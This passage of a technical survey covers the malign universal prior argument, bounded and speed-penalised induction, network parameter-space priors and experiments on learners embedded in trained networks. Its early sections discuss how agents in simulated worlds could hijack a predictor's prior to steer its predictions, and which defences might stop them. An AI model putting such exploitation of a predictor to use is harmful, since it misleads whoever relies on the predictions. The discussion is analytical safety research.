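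Those beliefs are hard to write down, and Christiano describes them as inaccessible. Small errors matter because a prior that undervalues the real world by 20 bits leaves room for an embedded prior that starts with a millionth of the weight. One commenter on Wyeth's post argued that any prior that is wrong by a few orders of magnitude could be exploited by agents in worlds it overvalues. Wyeth replied that the obstacles he lists would protect many other priors too, and that one could choose a prior that gives simulations little weight.

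The review under Xu's article implies that a better list of simple worlds would not be enough. As long as hypotheses are claims about the predictor's own observations, each one has to include a link from the world to the sensor, and agents can provide that link in fewer bits. The reviewer thinks a robust defence probably requires a different kind of hypothesis.

When computing power is limited, the outer prior would have to match the embedded one in speed as well as in judgement. A commenter on *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* argued that a predictor that made the best possible use of its computing time could not contain a better one, but that the algorithms people build are rarely that efficient.

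Xu considers an easier defence, which is to make the choice of reference machine depend on precise historical details. Agents who could not predict the machine would lose the 20 to 30 bits they otherwise gain by targeting users whose machine favours them. This works only if those details are hard to simulate and agents in different worlds cannot coordinate, and Xu is not confident of either.

Christiano said in 2020 that finding the right prior should be "plan A" and looked plausible enough to work on. Checking whether a candidate prior is good enough would be difficult, because a predictor that puts almost all its weight on an agent's branch predicts just as accurately as one with the right prior until the agent has a reason to deviate.

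## Embedded learners in bounded predictors and trained networks

Nobody can run $M_U$, so a usable predictor has to limit the length and running time of its programs. These limits change which priors it can contain and how well those priors compete with direct hypotheses.

### Induction over programs with limited time and memory

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, proves an error bound like the one that the defender of bounded Solomonoff induction had claimed a few months earlier. The task is to predict a label $y_n$, which is 0 or 1, from an input $x_n$. The hypotheses are all the programs of exactly $T$ bits, with equal weights. For each prediction, a program starts fresh with $x_n$ copied onto its work tape, and its output gives the binary digits of the probability that $y_n$ is 1. The machine halts any program that reaches $t$ steps or runs out of its $s$ cells of work tape. The calculation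 is therefore finite, although with $T = 100$ there are about $10^{30}$ programs to run.

Let $\mu^*$ be any predictor that some program computes within these limits, and let $C(\mu^*)$ be the length of the shortest such program. If $L_N$ stands for the total expected log loss on the first $N$ labels, then

$$L_N(\text{inductor}) \le C(\mu^*) + L_N(\mu^*).$$

The proof again uses the regret bound for mixtures, since at least a fraction $2^{-C(\mu^*)}$ of the programs make the same predictions as $\mu^*$. Without computational limits, $\mu^*$ could be the true source. With them, the source may be too slow, so $\mu^*$ has to be a fast approximation and the bound includes its extra loss. If the approximation takes 500 bits and loses 0.01 bits per label more than the source, the inductor's total loss on a million labels exceeds the source's by at most 10,500 bits. Bushnaq accepts that some problems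 have no good fast predictor and does not know why so many real problems have one.

Each program gets only the current input, so a single program can learn from earlier labels only if the input includes a record of them, as it does when the input is all the text so far. The bound still applies in that case because it makes no assumption about where the inputs come from.

The invariance theorem holds in a weaker form. The interpreter's length still bounds the extra loss from changing machines, but interpretation also takes time. Up to constant factors, simulating $t$ steps takes $t\log_2 t$ steps, and simulating $s$ cells takes $s$ cells. Bushnaq's bound applies to another machine only if that machine's limits are correspondingly higher.

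A time limit removes the lower bound on an embedded prior's posterior share. That bound relied on $V$'s branch containing a full copy of $U$, but under a time limit the copy has fewer steps than the original. If the outer prior allows $10^{12}$ steps and we ignore constant factors, a prior inside it has about 29 billion, one inside that has just under a billion, and the next has 38 million. After ten levels, fewer than ten steps remain. Suppose the data come from a program that needs $10^{11}$ steps, and no faster program predicts them as well. The outer prior learns the pattern, but the embedded prior has too few steps to run the program. If the embedded prior's loss stays even a thousandth of a bit per label higher than the outer prior's, its posterior share tends to zero.

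### The time that inference takes

The two machines for Laplace's rule described earlier have the same output distribution, but one draws a bias and uses it to generate outputs, while the other updates on its data. For other priors, these two methods can have very different running times.

An embedded prior over all $k$-bit programs that each run for $\tau$ steps can be included as a group of programs, each consisting of an interpreter and one choice of the $k$ bits. Each program runs one hypothesis, which takes $\tau$ steps plus the time for interpretation, and the outer predictor does the updating. A single program that does the updating itself has to run all $2^k$ hypotheses and average their predictions. With a limit of $10^{12}$ steps and $\tau = 10^6$, it can run about a million hypotheses, so $k$ is at most 20. A direct program consisting of an interpreter and the right 20 bits has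 about the same total of length and log loss as this single program, and runs a million times faster.

Some learners avoid this exhaustive search. Laplace's rule averages over infinitely many biases by keeping two counts. Context tree weighting, a standard method for binary data, averages over sources in which the next bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. Each source has a tree that specifies how far back to look in each case. The method averages over all trees of depth up to 24, of which there are more than $2^{9{,}000{,}000}$, by updating 25 nodes per bit, because the trees share most of their parts. A time limit therefore mainly penalises learners whose hypotheses have no shared structure, such as arbitrary programs.

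The limit can also help learners by excluding direct hypotheses. If simulating a world exactly takes $10^{20}$ steps per label and the limit is $10^{12}$, the limit excludes the exact program, however short it is. It also excludes a program that simulates a whole universe until a civilisation appears in it. The remaining programs either have fast approximations written into them or are learners that find such approximations from the data. If the approximations take 5,000 bits to write down, while a fast learner takes 300 bits and loses 2,000 more bits before it finds them, the learner leads by 2,700 bits.

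With unlimited time, the coding argument rules out a lead much larger than the fixed overhead $d$, because a learner's weights and a codeword together make a direct program. But that program may have to generate a very long list of codewords before it reaches the right one. If this takes longer than the time limit, the learner can keep a large lead.

### Charging for time instead of limiting it

A prior can also lower a program's weight gradually as its running time grows. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, list one such prior, Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior of 2002, among the approximations to Solomonoff induction. A simple rule of this type gives a program of $\ell$ bits that runs for $t$ steps the weight

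$$\frac{2^{-\ell}}{t} = 2^{-(\ell+\log_2 t)}.$$

Doubling the running time then costs as much as adding one bit to the program. Recall that an inductor of $I$ bits gives a shorter explanation than a world program of $W$ bits when $W - I > q$, where $q$ is the world's cost under the inductor's prior. With this charge for time, the condition becomes

$$W - I > q + \log_2\frac{t_{\text{inductor}}}{t_{\text{world}}}.$$

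The table applies this to the earlier example with $W = 1{,}000$, $I = 300$ and $q = 600$.

| How the inductor works | Running time relative to the world program | Inductor's lead (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, no charge for time | any | 100 |
| Tries all $2^{600}$ hypotheses | $2^{600}$ | −500 |
| Uses a shortcut to the right hypothesis | $10^6$ | 80 |
| Finds an equally accurate cheap approximation | $10^{-15}$ | 150 |

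A gradual penalty on computation time falls far more heavily on exhaustive inference than on slow physics. The time needed to try every hypothesis doubles with each extra bit, so the penalty is as large as the number of bits searched. A world that takes $10^{30}$ steps to simulate is penalized by only about 100 bits. A gradual penalty therefore keeps many slow worlds that a fixed time limit would exclude.

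### From programs to network parameters

Christiano argued in 2020 that his claim about indirect explanations applies to neural networks as well as to Solomonoff induction. A deep network can represent a very broad class of functions, but the prior implicit in training it is much worse than a careful reasoner's. Parameters that implement a better prior and reason from it may therefore fit the data better than parameters that describe the data directly. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* also extends the problem of agents inside Solomonoff induction to sufficiently large convolutional networks.

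Bushnaq's second bound shows what would play the role of program length. It starts from a uniform prior over a box of possible parameter values. For a particular setting $w^*$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, let $C(w^*,\varepsilon)$ be minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of the box whose functions match that of $w^*$, to within $\varepsilon$ bits of log loss, on every input and label. Then

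$$L_N(\text{inductor}) \le C(w^*,\varepsilon) + N\varepsilon + L_N(w^*).$$

If a network can implement a learner, the learner's weight is the volume of the parameter settings that implement it. The tolerance is needed because specifying real-valued parameters exactly could take infinitely many bits. Suppose $C$ is 1,000 bits at a tolerance of 0.001 and 1,330 bits at 0.0001. The looser tolerance gives the better bound with 100,000 labels (1,100 bits against 1,340), but the tighter one is better with a million (1,430 bits against 2,000).

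Singular learning theory, an older account of Bayesian learning on networks, assumes that all examples are drawn independently from one distribution. Bushnaq drops this assumption, so the bound still holds if the inputs later change, but the functions have to match on every possible input, not just on average over the training data. The bound also applies to an average over all parameter settings, whereas ordinary training adjusts a single setting step by step. Estimating $C$ for a real network is still an open problem, so nobody yet knows whether a learner or a direct description takes up more of a network's parameter space.

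Unlike two programming languages, the two priors may not be interchangeable up to a constant. Bushnaq conjectures that a bounded machine can match any function of a network, needing only an additional description of the network's architecture. This seems plausible, because a program can simulate a network to any desired precision. The converse is that a network can match any bounded program, needing only an additional description of the machine in its parameters. Bushnaq thinks this is false for arbitrary architectures, since the definition of a network used here even covers families of polynomials. It might hold for networks that can simulate a bounded universal machine, which includes transformers that write out intermediate steps.

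Bushnaq tried to prove this for transformers but couldn't keep the unused parameters from interfering with the simulated program. The attempts gave bounds that multiply the program's length by a factor. If that factor is real, the network resembles the language in which every character must be written ten times, but it has no interpreter to avoid the repetition. Christiano's claim doesn't need the full converse, only that one good learner takes up a large enough share of the parameter space.

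### Networks trained on random programs

Training on data from many sources can produce a learner inside a network. If each training sequence comes from a different randomly chosen source, the predictor with the lowest expected log loss is the Bayesian mixture over those sources. A network that closely approximates this mixture has to infer the source from the sequence it is reading, while its parameters stay fixed.

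Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind used random programs as the sources. They first define a computable version of the universal prior, which keeps only programs of at most $L$ bits, stops each after $s$ steps, and cuts off the output at $n$ symbols:

$$M_{s,L,n}(x) = \sum_{p:\,\ell(p)\le L,\;U^s(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)} \quad\text{for } \ell(x)\le n.$$

Here $U^s(p)=x*$ means that the output of $p$ after $s$ steps begins with $x$. As the limits rise, the bounded predictor approaches the universal prior. A network trained on enough samples would also approach the universal prior if the network could represent it and training could find the right parameters. The paper calls these assumptions unrealistic.

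For the experiments, they wrote BrainPhoque, a variant of Brainfuck with seven instructions. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed at most 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. Because uniformly random programs rarely do anything interesting, they sampled from a distribution that produced 137 times as many interesting ones. They prove that, under mild conditions, such a change of distribution gives the prior of another universal machine.

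The experiments covered five types of network, including transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. Each type came in three sizes, and each network was trained on 64 million sequences. Larger networks had lower regret, and regret rose with the length of the program behind the data. Every network also beat a baseline that scores each output by the prior probability of a shortened version of the program that produced it. This is a modest result, because many other programs may print the same output, so the full mixture could do much better than the baseline.

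In a separate, more precise test, the team trained networks on the sources for which context tree weighting is the optimal predictor, with trees of depth up to 24. On 6,000 test sequences of 256 bits, the largest transformers and LSTMs matched the optimal method. Averaging over an astronomical number of hypotheses thus need not take a network an astronomical amount of time, at least when the hypotheses share as much structure as these do. On sequences of 1,024 bits, however, the LSTMs did best and the transformers failed, so the rule the transformers had learned agrees with Bayesian inference at the training length but not beyond it. Grau-Moya and colleagues mainly attribute the failure to the way transformers encode positions.

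What the networks learned from random programs transferred only partly to other data. Transformers became slightly more accurate on a set of 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, and LSTMs gained most on the tree sources. The paper says it cannot guarantee that the networks reproduce the universality of Solomonoff induction.

### Memorising tasks or learning a general rule

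Matching the best predictor for the training data doesn't show how a network will treat a source it has never seen. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) study this by training transformers on a fixed set of $D$ tasks drawn from a broader distribution. They compare each network with two Bayesian predictors. The memorising predictor has a prior over only the $D$ training tasks, and the generalising predictor has a prior over the whole distribution.

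In the simplest of their three settings, a task is an urn with balls of several types in unknown proportions, and each training sequence consists of draws from one of the $D$ urns. The proportions come from a uniform distribution, so the generalising predictor is an extension of Laplace's rule. With eight types of ball, it gives a type that has appeared $n_i$ times in $n$ draws the probability $(n_i+1)/(n+8)$. The memorising predictor infers which of the $D$ urns the balls probably came from. The other two settings are linear regression with noisy data and a classification task in which the network must label a noisy copy of an item it has just seen.

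Wurgaft and colleagues measure each network's distance from the two predictors and place it on a scale from 0, where it predicts like the generalising predictor, to 1, where it predicts like the memorising one. They vary $D$ and the amount of training, and find the same pattern in all three settings. Networks memorise when there are few tasks and generalise when there are many. At intermediate values of $D$, they first come close to the generalising predictor and later move to the memorising one, which does worse on new tasks.

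According to the paper, a network learns the general rule first, even though memorising gives a lower loss on the training tasks, because of a trade-off between loss and complexity. The paper models training as Bayesian updating over the two predictors, with a prior that favours the simpler one, and the network's output as an average of their predictions weighted by their posterior probabilities. The general rule has more weight early in training because it is simpler, and the memorising predictor overtakes it once its lower loss has added up over enough data.

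In a rough calculation for the urns, the generalising predictor loses about 13 bits more, on average, over a sequence of 128 draws than someone who knows the proportions. The memorising predictor loses at most $\log_2 D$ bits more, which is 6 bits for 64 urns and 10 bits for 1,024, so it saves at least 7 bits per sequence in the first case and 3 in the second. If storing each urn takes 20 bits, the total saving exceeds the storage after about 180 sequences with 64 urns and about 6,800 with 1,024. Increasing the number of urns 16-fold therefore increases the number of sequences needed about 37-fold. Wurgaft and colleagues also predict and find that the time until a network switches to memorising grows faster than linearly with $D$, although the scale of real training is very different from this idealised case.

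Their full model has three free parameters. They report that, without using the networks' weights, it predicts the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, including under conditions they did not use to fit it.

The trade-off has the same form as the condition for an embedded prior to lead, which compares description length plus log loss, but the details match less closely. Exact Bayesian updating counts every bit of log loss in full, while the model assumes that a network's loss falls as a power of the amount of training data. The model's parameters also have to be fitted to the networks, and it includes only two predictors, both chosen by the researchers.

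More importantly, both of those predictors are learners. Each sequence comes from a newly chosen task, so no description of a single source could predict the training data well. The experiments show that training can move a network from a broad embedded prior to a narrow one, and description length and log loss largely explain this shift. They don't test whether training would produce a learner rather than a direct hypothesis when both fit the data, and they provide no evidence about learners with goals.

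### Approximations that need not agree

Sterkenburg doubts that we can learn anything about networks from the theory of universal priors if the networks only approximate such priors. Every computable predictor counts as an approximation to some universal prior, so calling a trained network an approximation doesn't distinguish it from any other computable predictor.

He considers the idea just as weak when taken as advice, because no computable approximation can learn every computable pattern. The theory also gives no way to tell which approximation works better on a finite amount of data. He thinks this leaves little more than the suggestion to include as many hypotheses as possible. An argument for a particular machine or way of approximating it is an argument for a particular inductive bias.

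Sterkenburg applies this to a 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues, who set a network's parameters at random and recorded which function on binary inputs it computed. Functions with short descriptions came up far more often, and a function's probability roughly halved for each additional bit of description. Mingard and colleagues measured description length with a standard compression method and noted a similarity to Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting as evidence about one network's bias. But every predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, so a match with one compressor doesn't make the network's prior a stand-in for a universal one.

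He also cites a dilemma that Neth posed in 2023. Defenders of Solomonoff induction answer worries about the choice of machine by noting that all universal priors converge with each other on data from a computable source. They answer the worry that it is uncomputable by pointing to computable approximations. But two computable approximations need not converge with each other, so the second answer undermines the first.

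For example, suppose two inductors in Bushnaq's bounded induction use different machines, both with a limit of 1,000 steps. A pattern takes 900 steps per label on the first machine and about 9,000 through an interpreter on the second. If the second machine has no faster program for the pattern, the first inductor learns it while the second may go on predicting at chance forever. Raising the second machine's limit solves the problem for this pattern but not for slower ones. One could also require all approximations to give positive probability to the same sequences, but by Putnam's argument each gives probability zero to some computable sequence, so they would all rule out that sequence in advance.

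The dilemma matters less to someone who wants to know what one particular network has learned. But the objections do rule out assuming that a network contains a learner just because universal priors contain one another. Universal priors do so by definition, whereas a network contains a given learner only if its architecture can implement that learner in the available time, and the learner's weight depends on the network's own bias and training. Whether a learner is present, and with how much weight, has to be established for each type of network, as the experiments on urns and random programs began to do for small ones.
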